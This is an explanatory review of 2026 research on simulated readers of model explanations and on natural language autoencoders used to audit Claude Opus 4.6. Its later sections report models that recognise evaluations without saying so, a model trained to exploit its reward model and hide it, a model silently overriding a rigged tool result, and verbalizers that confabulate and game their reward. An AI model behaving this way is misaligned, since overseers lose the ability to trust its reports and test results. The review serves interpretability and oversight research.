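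The researchers say that simulated users do not replace real ones. They regard their results as an approximation that can help people decide which human studies are worth paying for. They also cite earlier work in which conclusions from simulated users tended to correlate with those from people.

### A high score without an explanation

Poché later re-examined the test with a largely different team in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They used six datasets, new classifiers and four open models as readers: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen as the reader, the test broadly reproduced the original ranking. When given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, readers scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

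This is surprising because the reader must have predicted some of the classifier's errors without seeing an explanation or a single example of its behaviour. If the classifier gets 50 of 100 test texts right, a reader with a score of 0.7 has predicted 70 of its answers. At most 50 of these can be answers the classifier got right, so the reader must have predicted at least 20 of its 50 errors, or 40%.

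A reader that only knew the right answers would score 0.5, so to get this result the reader must be making some of the same mistakes as the classifier. For example, both may mistake a surgeon's biography for a physician's, or both may be right where the dataset's label is wrong. In either case, much of the score comes from the reader's general knowledge of the task.

On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the readers solved the task themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. Given only the class names, every reader matched the correct label more than 90% of the time. They matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, with or without explanations. They had at least some of the information they needed to predict its mistakes, but they kept giving the correct answer.

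Explanations changed little on the other datasets. For three of the four readers, concepts raised the score by only one to three points on average. Highlighting influential words gave a significant gain with only one reader, and written reasons for each prediction did not reliably help any of them. All the explanations lowered the average scores of the fourth reader, Llama, in most cases significantly. Across prompts, a reader gave the same answers 77% to 90% of the time, even when one prompt contained only the class names.

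The gains may be small because the concepts contain little that the reader doesn't already know, or because the reader fails to use what they contain. A comparison of two methods suggests that the reader's failure is at least part of the cause. For the class "dentist", the sparse autoencoder's leading concept includes "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD's includes "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", which are marked as evidence against the class. The sparse autoencoder's concept is more informative about dentists, but both methods scored 0.712 on this group of occupations.

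Gains were clearest on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance in short comments. But explicitly telling the reader to imitate another classifier, even when the reader disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores. Poché and colleagues propose a "shortcut hypothesis" that readers mainly solve the task themselves and explanations make only small changes. They stress that their evidence does not show that readers ignore explanations. The gains from concepts were statistically significant for three of the four readers.

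### A second shortcut when class names are hidden

One version of ConSim replaces "surgeon" and "dentist" with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" to prevent readers from solving the task directly. A reader who sees only these labels should do no better than chance. To do better, the reader has to work out what the labels mean from the examples and explanations.

But when the class names are hidden, an explanation can raise the score just by revealing which class is which. Poché and colleagues tested this with a baseline called *classes-as-concepts*, in which every concept is the name of a class. If the names are visible, the reader learns that the classifier predicts "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon", and the score is only 0.002 higher than with no explanation. The reader learns that Class_0 goes with "surgeon" if the names are hidden.

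With names hidden, this empty explanation scored higher than every real method. The average score with it was 0.138 higher than with no explanation and 0.022 higher than with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's gain over no explanation was therefore about 0.116, all of which could come from words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", which reveal the class almost as clearly as its name. Hiding class names inside the explanations wouldn't prevent this, because synonyms and related words would still reveal the classes.

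The leakage adjustment used with T5 would not detect this leak, because it checks only whether an explanation reveals the answer to the same example. Here the explanations concern earlier examples and reveal what the labels mean. Measuring this kind of leak requires a separate baseline.

Poché and colleagues recommend including classes-as-concepts, or something similar, whenever class names are hidden. They also recommend:

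- testing more of the target model's errors, because these separate its behaviour from the right answer;
- choosing new or difficult tasks that the reader cannot easily solve from general knowledge;
- using several readers, preferably the better models, and reporting results for each;
- repeating the test with enough random samples, and reporting the size of an effect as well as its statistical significance.

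The simulated readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations. The experiments included no human readers. People would recognise a favourable film review, but nobody has measured how often they would predict the classifiers' mistakes.

### People and language models on the same questions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared the two kinds of reader directly. They used StrategyQA and, unlike Chen and colleagues, tested every reader with and without explanations. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. In a second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation. The follow-up questions came from seven methods, including asking a language model to write them, replacing a key word, and changing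 "all" to "some".

People predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the reasons they gave suggest why. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's next answer.

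Explanations appeared to help language models far more than people. The gain was about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 points for the stronger GPT-4.1. But much of this improvement came from the models guessing more often. They could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no.

For one set of explanations and follow-up questions, both written by GPT-4, the results for GPT-4.1 were:

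| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions it tried to answer | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct, out of those it tried | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |

The simulated reader's overall accuracy rose by 15 points, but its accuracy on the questions it tried rose by only two points. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined to answer, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%. The scoring rule therefore accounts for roughly half of the gain. The remaining gain is still larger than the human volunteers' gain, although they saw only a sample of the questions.

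The models' predictions also differed from people's. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer as a person 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1 is more capable but agreed with people no more often, averaging 57% across question types in both phases. If the model and the person each said yes half the time, 60% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.2.

In the 2023 study, GPT-4's kappa on StrategyQA was 0.486. That study's readers had passed a test, followed detailed rules, and could say that an explanation implied no answer, whereas Hong and Roth's volunteers had to guess even when they had no idea. A language model can agree well with trained annotators who apply a shared rule and still predict poorly what ordinary users will conclude. This matters for a human proxy because most people who read an explanation of an AI system will not have trained for it.

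Accuracy also depended on the type of follow-up question. When the follow-up reversed an assumption of the original question, people were right only 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, which is worse than guessing. When it added relevant facts, they were right 76% of the time without explanations and 82% with them. A study that used only one of these types would reach a different conclusion about how predictable the model is.

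### When explanations help and when they mislead

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that models' explanations of their own decisions helped other models predict their behaviour. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model was explaining itself. These gains were 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. For example, a reader that goes from 70% to 80% accuracy has made a third of the possible improvement, which is roughly what the best explanations achieved. The conclusion held when the researchers changed the set of readers or the baseline, and when readers saw the model's reasoning instead of the explanation written for users.

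In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result. They searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and had an AI agent investigate its causes by editing the prompt. In one conversation, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that produces random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". In the test, a reader predicts whether such an edit will change the behaviour. An edit counts as changing it if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15.

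The researchers asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five readers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The readers predicted the models' behaviour no better with these explanations than with the conversation alone. After training on the agent's findings, the models wrote more specific explanations, which helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate.

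Suppose, for example, that an explanation points to the right prediction 70% of the time and that every reader follows it. A weak reader who would have been right 60% of the time improves to 70%, while a strong reader who would have been right 80% of the time falls to 70%. The strong reader does worse because it trusts the explanation too much, and it could have stayed at 80% by ignoring it. Karvonen and colleagues give a similar account, in which confident but often wrong details mislead readers who can already predict well from the conversation.

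The table compares the 2026 studies.

| Study | Behaviour to predict | Readers | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poché and colleagues | Text classification, class names visible | Four open models | Concepts add 1 to 3 points for three readers; none help Llama |
| Hong and Roth | Answers to follow-up questions | 28 volunteers | +2 points |
| Hong and Roth | Answers to follow-up questions | GPT-4.1 | About +15 points, partly from declining less often |
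| Mayne and colleagues | Classification of structured data | Several language models | +3.8 to +10.8 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Unexpected behaviour in conversations | Five language models | None before training; afterwards, weak readers gain and strong ones lose |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the positive one because the behaviour being explained was different. A decision about structured data depends on a short list of known features, so an explanation can name the ones that mattered, and a reader can apply it to the next case. Behaviour in a long conversation has many possible causes, and an explanation can name a real one without covering the edit the reader has to judge. Their method also selects behaviour that looks mistaken or odd, and a model is unlikely to explain a mistake it hasn't detected, such as misreading a function.

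Training the explainer cannot be the main reason for the difference, because its explanations had already failed to help before training. One study's use of stronger readers is not the whole reason either, because those untrained explanations helped none of the five readers.

The same study tested methods that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. Claude Opus 4.8 could consult one of these tools before predicting the effect of an edit. None of the tools made its predictions better than they were when it read only the conversation, and the result was the same with predictors from two other companies. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output included this connection for only 0.6%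 of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Some outputs misled the predictor. In one conversation, Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from another tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions contained phrases about famous streamers, and xqc is a famous streamer, so the predictor treated the default setting as irrelevant. Its probability that changing the setting would change the behaviour fell from 0.56 to 0.32, although changing it eliminated the behaviour.

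These tools have helped with models that researchers trained to hide something. The hidden word or goal often appears in the tool's output but nowhere in the prompt, which makes it easy to spot. The cause of naturally occurring behaviour is usually in the prompt, where a capable reader can already see it. The negative result therefore concerns what the tools add for a strong reader of the conversation, and they might still help a weaker one.

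Whether an explanation helps thus depends on how well the reader would have done without it and how far the reader trusts it. Poché and colleagues' advice to prefer better models makes sense for finding out what information an explanation contains. A simulated reader used to test whether the explanation would help people should match them in both unaided accuracy and trust, and the strongest available model may not. Hong and Roth's volunteers were right only 61% of the time without explanations, which left them room to improve, but explanations barely raised their accuracy and made them much more confident.

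## Training a speaker and a listener together on activations

OpenAI's simulator graded explanations that another model had already written. The *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, instead trains the speaker and the listener together. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Here the input is an activation, and the compressed form is an explanation of a few hundred tokens in English. The speaker, or *verbalizer*, writes the explanation, and the listener, or *reconstructor*, turns it back into an activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor recovers the original activation well.

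This design can be trained without correct explanations, but it still needs a human proxy because the verbalizer starts from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Much of the later research examines how much the verbalizer's explanations depend on those summaries.

### From activation to text and back

Both networks start as copies of the target model, which itself stays unchanged. A round trip has three steps:

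1. The target model reads a text. Researchers record its activation h for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, and rescale h to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation takes the place of one token in this prompt, and the verbalizer writes an explanation z.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that produced h, reads z. A learned linear map then converts its last activation into a guess, ĥ.

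Training minimizes the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's guesses give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The FVE is 1 for a perfect pair and 0 for a pair that does no better than guessing the mean.

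A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70 doesn't show which 30% of the variance is missing. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out of the explanation lowers the FVE by about 0.01, while getting the last word of the input wrong may lower it far more.

### The two updates

In each training step, the verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch, and then both networks learn from them.

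The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with an explanation as the input and the original activation as the target. Each update adjusts its weights slightly to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖².

The verbalizer can't learn this way, because its weights affect the error only through its choice of words, and words don't change by small amounts. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the reward

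r(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ‖²

For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare explanations of the same activation with one another. Suppose three explanations lead to errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The average reward is −0.20, so the update makes the first explanation more likely and the third less likely. Every word in an explanation gets the same reward, so a false detail in the first one can become more likely too.

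Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two changes to this update in practice. They use −log‖h − ĥ‖ as the reward, which they don't consider strictly necessary. They also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the verbalizer's starting point:

β × KL(current verbalizer ‖ initial verbalizer)

This is the same KL divergence that Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs, but here it compares two distributions over explanations. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drift.

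The reconstructor (the listener) learns from whatever the verbalizer (the speaker) currently writes, so each adapts to the other. Neither update involves any other reader, so the pair could in principle develop conventions that only the reconstructor can decode.

### Where a model of human description enters

Before further training, a copy of the target model responds with nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, because it has never received that kind of input. In some early runs that started from such a copy, the explanations degenerated into garbled text even though FVE went up. Anthropic therefore begins with a *warm start*, in which both networks learn from examples before any reinforcement learning.

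To make the examples, the researchers cut text snippets off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe the text up to that point. The verbalizer learned to produce the description from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description. The prompt asked Claude for the four or five features most important for predicting what comes next, focusing on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text, which has no assistant whose motives Claude might guess at, but they did not study the issue carefully.

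One snippet describes arrests at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed completing, that the style was that of a formal historical chronicle, and that the quotations in the section headings suggested dialogue to come. These are sensible remarks about the text, but Claude never saw the activation. The warm start pairs the activation with Claude's description because both belong to the same snippet, which is the matching by shared situation that Andreas and colleagues set out to avoid. The warm-started verbalizer therefore closely resembles MILAN's captioner, with Claude in place of the paid annotators.

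The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount to FVE. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

Claude continues to influence the verbalizer after the warm start, because the drift penalty penalizes any departure from what the verbalizer learned during that stage. The verbalizer keeps Claude's format of short paragraphs with bold headings throughout. It is harder to tell whether it also keeps Claude's assumptions about what a language model thinks.

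### What improves with training

Researchers can sometimes be fairly sure of one thing an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation makes it plain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests of this kind, in which another model had to work out the answer from the explanations. Performance on all five improved over training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 pair's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

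A language model given the full text would do well on all these tests, so the tests can compare verbalizers but don't show that anyone needs one to get the answers. The results do show that FVE is a poor way to compare pairs built for different models, because the Opus 4.6 pair had the lowest FVE of the three throughout but the best results on four of the five tests.

The researchers also retrained verbalizers from several stages of training to answer specific questions about activations. All of them did better than a model that had never practised turning activations into text. But the version with only the warm start sometimes beat versions with more reinforcement learning, which suggests that much of the skill comes from Claude's summaries.

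Other properties did not improve. Writing quality declined steadily, and the rate of false claims about the input stayed high and roughly flat.

### Which claims are true

To study these false claims, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims and judge them. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For example, on a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. Most of the false claims similarly had the right subject but an invented detail. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading explanations for their themes and for claims that recur.

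The researchers also tested whether the reconstructor could detect confabulations. If a claim doesn't reflect the activation, deleting it should make little difference to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims increased reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

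Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this ordering reflects closeness to the subject more than truth. A false claim about the Joseon dynasty still helps the reconstructor find the right region, and true claims do best because they tend to be closest. This fits the flat rate of false claims, which should have fallen if training rewarded truth. They also point out that every deleted claim was about the input text. The test therefore gives no information about claims such as "the model is planning to deceive".

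Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited the pair that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The audit replaced 1,517 specific claims in the explanations, one at a time, with false alternatives. The unedited explanations scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases and by more than 0.02 in 4.2%.

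These figures are lower bounds because the method misses a lot. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, it detected that topic only 28% of the time. When Dingeto trained a simple classifier directly on the activations, it was about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject, so the activations may have barely encoded many of the specifics that the verbalizer nevertheless stated.

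As a remedy, Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstructor depends on. The reward went up both times, but a separate audit found no improvement in the claims. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to look for problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model switched languages, and in one transcript they did so before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

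In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and used that. A separate method, which traces how features inside the model affect its output, supported this.

The reconstructor also allows a more direct test, in which researchers edit an explanation, reconstruct an activation from each version, and add the difference to the target model's own activation. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones. This edit, when applied strongly enough, eliminated "rabbit", and about half the completions rhymed on "mouse" or "house" as intended. They also changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in explanations of a prompt that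 rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld accept that the model's internal state affects its choice of number, but think the state could equally represent the instructions or be a tendency toward a certain output.

The most important use was to measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use, and it may not mention the suspicion. The researchers took explanations of 50 random tokens from each response, and a grading model decided whether each explanation referred to an evaluation. If at least one did, the whole transcript counted as aware. Anthropic found awareness in 16% of tests of destructive behaviour while coding, although Claude never voiced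 it in those tests, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in conversations from ordinary users.

Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%. The grader is a proxy for human readers, so this is the right way to check it, and the result shows that it grades these texts much as two people who know the project do. The researchers found it hard to specify the distinction between an explanation that only describes a task in the format of a benchmark and one that implies the model has noticed it is being tested.

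Even a perfect grader would count "this is a safety evaluation context" if the verbalizer had confabulated it, and so would both researchers.

Agreement of 97% per explanation also doesn't mean 97% agreement per transcript, because one error among a transcript's 50 explanations is enough to misclassify it. Suppose the grader wrongly flagged 0.35% of explanations, independently. It would then flag 1 − 0.9965⁵⁰, or 16%, of transcripts in which no explanation referred to a test. A hand check of 186 explanations would have about an even chance of finding no such error. The low rate in ordinary conversations makes errors this frequent unlikely in general, but the grader would be expected to fail on transcripts that resemble benchmarks, and ordinary conversations seldom do.

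The better evidence comes from experiments that changed the model's activations or its prompts. Pushing the activations toward a direction associated with being tested raised measured awareness, and pushing them the other way lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it the same. These results are hard to explain by grading errors alone. Šekrst and Geld object that the results show only that some state differs between tests and real use. That state could be a response to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting, without any belief about being tested.

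Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested, because the rule of one explanation in 50 is arbitrary. On a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than Claude expressed openly, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where Claude expressed it.

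Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the model that scored its answers, and to hide this. An AI agent investigated the altered model and succeeded if it identified this exploitation as the common cause of odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in under 3% with other tools. The researchers had not trained the autoencoder on the documents describing the flaws, but it started as a copy of the altered model and so inherited what that model had learned.

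The advantage disappeared when the agent could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, where a search for "reward model" found the relevant ones almost immediately. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from a later layer described individual habits but not their common cause. A model again did the grading. Two researchers graded 22 of the agent's reports by hand and adjusted the grading rules until the model's grades matched theirs. This match is weaker evidence than agreement on new reports would be, because the researchers adjusted the rules to fit these 22.

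### Starting from false summaries

In July 2026, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested how much the explanations depend on Claude's summaries by changing only the summaries in the training. They used Anthropic's code and Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With normal summaries, their pair reached an FVE of 0.70, a little below Anthropic's 0.75.

In the first experiment, they ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a saying of the Roman senator Cato. The sentence is very unlikely to reflect anything in Qwen, so any trace of it in the explanations would have to come from the summaries. After the warm start, the verbalizer added the sentence to every explanation. It stopped completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning.

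They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, which it did with phrases such as "like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". Training took slightly longer to remove this. Carthage appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps, in 0.6% after 200, and in two out of 1,000 at the end. One of those two was about Carthage College, and neither expressed fondness for the city.

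Zhang and Turner's explanation is that the verbalizer could use at most 150 tokens, and the ones about Carthage gave the reconstructor no information about the activation. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove material from the warm start that doesn't vary with the activation or that wastes space. But it may keep a false statement that does vary with the activation, because the reconstructor can learn to use it.

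In the third experiment, Claude had to write false statements related to the text. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Zhang and Turner then compared the resulting speaker and listener with the normal pair. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for how true it was of the text. Zhang and Turner call true claims "plausible", because a claim can be true of the text without describing what the model computed.

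| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The pair trained on false summaries was almost as good at reconstruction as the normal pair, though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. So nearly all of the difference in plausibility came from the training summaries, and FVE barely reflected it. Reinforcement learning made the pair trained on false summaries slightly more truthful and the normal pair much less truthful.

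Zhang and Turner suggest two compatible reasons for this. The first is that reconstruction relies mostly on the few true parts of an explanation. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to make everything false, and the paragraph about the last token is by far the most important for reconstruction. A pair trained only on these final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false statements still vary systematically with the text, so the reconstructor can learn what each kind of falsehood implies.

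The penalty for drifting also holds the verbalizer close to its warm start, so it penalized the second pair for moving from false statements to true ones. A weaker penalty might have allowed more correction, so the experiment shows only what Anthropic's recipe as a whole does with bad summaries.

It's unclear how far these results apply to larger models. Zhang and Turner used one small, fairly old model and a reduced dataset. They report that the Opus 4.6 pair's claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details, at an FVE of only 0.61. Different models judged the two sets of claims, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is probably too large to be due to the judges alone. Nobody has repeated the experiment with false summaries on a model the size of Opus 4.6.

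### Rewarding more than the average activation

Two months later, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a single judge to measure false claims in several models. The judge labelled each claim as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or unsupported. In the four pairs Anthropic had released for open models, the share of contradicted or unsupported claims was 92.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1% for Gemma-3-12B, 76.3% for Gemma-3-27B and 76.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Larger models seem to confabulate less, but their rates are still high.

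They also trained new pairs for three models with Anthropic's recipe. False claims and writing defects increased as FVE rose. This agrees with the result for Zhang and Turner's normal pair, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate for Claude. The reason for the difference is unknown. The explanations also became more informative, since a model that read them got better at answering questions that distinguished the source text from a similar one, such as whether Alice lent Bob a book or Bob lent it to Alice.

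Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Activations and guesses both have length 1, so the squared distance between an activation h and a guess u is 2 − 2(h · u), where h · u is the sum of the products of their entries. Many activations can lead to the same explanation. If their average is μ, the smallest average error that any guess can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

The best possible error thus depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The best possible error is therefore 2 with or without the explanation, and the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and useful statement.

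Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the explanation. The blurred copy is

x = a × h + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

and the reconstructor has to work out the noise. Suppose that the activation points east and the blurred copy points roughly northeast. From the copy alone, north and east are about equally likely. "East or west" eliminates north, which lets the reconstructor make a better guess. The verbalizer's reward adds up this benefit over many levels of noise, because a copy that is nearly clean gives the answer away and one that is almost pure noise brings back the original problem. In this example, the explanation earns about log 2, or 0.69, more than an uninformative one.

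The table compares the new reward with the standard one. The accuracy figures cover 12 tasks in which a model had to use the explanation to identify properties of the source text, such as topic or tense.

| Target model | Reward | Accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
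| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA preserved the accuracy and reduced false claims by 8 to 17 percentage points. On a separate test of predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, it did better for Gemma and somewhat worse for the other two. Most of the improvement comes from preventing the rise in false claims that the standard reward causes, since the rate stayed near or below its level after the warm start. For every model, most claims were still false or unsupported.

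The argument about averages explains why the new reward can credit more information, but not why the verbalizer should invent less. Flow-NLA still rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, true or false, and Lek and colleagues treat its effect on confabulation as an empirical finding. They caution that they can't attribute the improvement to the reward alone because they ran the models differently. Their judge also skipped claims about hidden computation, so the lower confabulation rates apply only to claims about the source text.

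## Why successful reconstruction does not fix what the words mean

The pair that learned from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal pair, although nearly all of its claims were implausible. Denamganaï has since proved that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn anything true from the explanations.

### Swapping the words

Suppose a target model has only two activations, one for conversations about trademarks and one for conversations about copyright. The verbalizer names each correctly, and the reconstructor turns each word back into the right activation. If we swap the two words in both networks, the verbalizer writes "copyright" for the trademark activation, and the reconstructor still rebuilds the trademark activation from that word.

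| Pair | Activation | Explanation | Reconstruction | A person concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | trademark | "trademark" | trademark | trademark |
| Original | copyright | "copyright" | copyright | copyright |
| Swapped | trademark | "copyright" | trademark | copyright |
| Swapped | copyright | "trademark" | copyright | trademark |

Both pairs reconstruct every activation perfectly, but a person who reads the explanations is always right with the first pair and always wrong with the second. Similarly, either lantern code would have worked for Paul Revere and the sexton, but a passer-by who knew only one code would have misread the other.

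Denamganaï's first proposition covers swaps of any size. Let σ be a reversible rule that replaces every possible text with another. If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, the swapped verbalizer writes σ(z) wherever V would write z, and the swapped reconstructor undoes σ before reading the text as R would. For any activation h, the round trip through the swapped pair is

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

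which is also the round trip through the original pair. A reconstruction score depends only on the activations that go in and come out, so both pairs get the same score. This holds for FVE and for any other measure of the round trip.

The second proposition concerns an outside reader, M, who uses an explanation to choose between several accounts of the activation. Let M′ be a reader who first applies σ to each explanation and then reads the result as M would. Then

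accuracy of M with the swapped verbalizer = accuracy of M′ with the original verbalizer

To prove this, suppose the original verbalizer writes z. M receives σ(z), while M′ receives z and converts it to σ(z). Both then judge the accounts by the same text, so they make the same choice. In the example, a person who reads the swapped explanations makes the same mistakes as a person who reads the correct explanations but takes each of the two words to mean the other.

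This second result is nearly true by definition, but the argument depends on it. A reader's accuracy depends on whether the pair's words mean what the reader takes them to mean, but the reconstruction score does not. If σ were a random swap, an explanation would help a reader no more than an unrelated text.

The propositions show that misleading pairs with perfect scores can exist, not that training produces them. Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and usefulness to a reader may still be correlated among the pairs that training produces. Some evidence supports this, since the Claude pairs did better on all five of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests as FVE rose. However, Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's finding that further training raised FVE but made the explanations no better, and sometimes worse, at revealing behaviours that researchers had planted in the target model.

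Unlike the reconstruction score, the full training objective depends on which code the pair uses, because it includes the penalty for drifting from the warm start. A pair that swapped its whole vocabulary would incur a large penalty. So if the verbalizer's English words keep their English meanings, this is probably mainly because of the summaries that Claude wrote as a human proxy.

### Tests for private conventions

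A pair could still develop a private convention on a smaller scale, such as using a particular adjective or paragraph order to signal something to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting explanations and measuring how far FVE fell. Paraphrasing, shuffling bullet points or translating into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but these changes also remove information that any reader might need. The researchers found little evidence of hidden signals, though they think enough training would probably produce them.

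These tests can detect a convention that depends on particular words, but not one that depends on meanings. Suppose the pair used every phrase about copyright to mean trademarks. A paraphrase would replace one phrase about copyright with another, so the reconstructor would still rebuild the trademark activation and FVE would hardly change.

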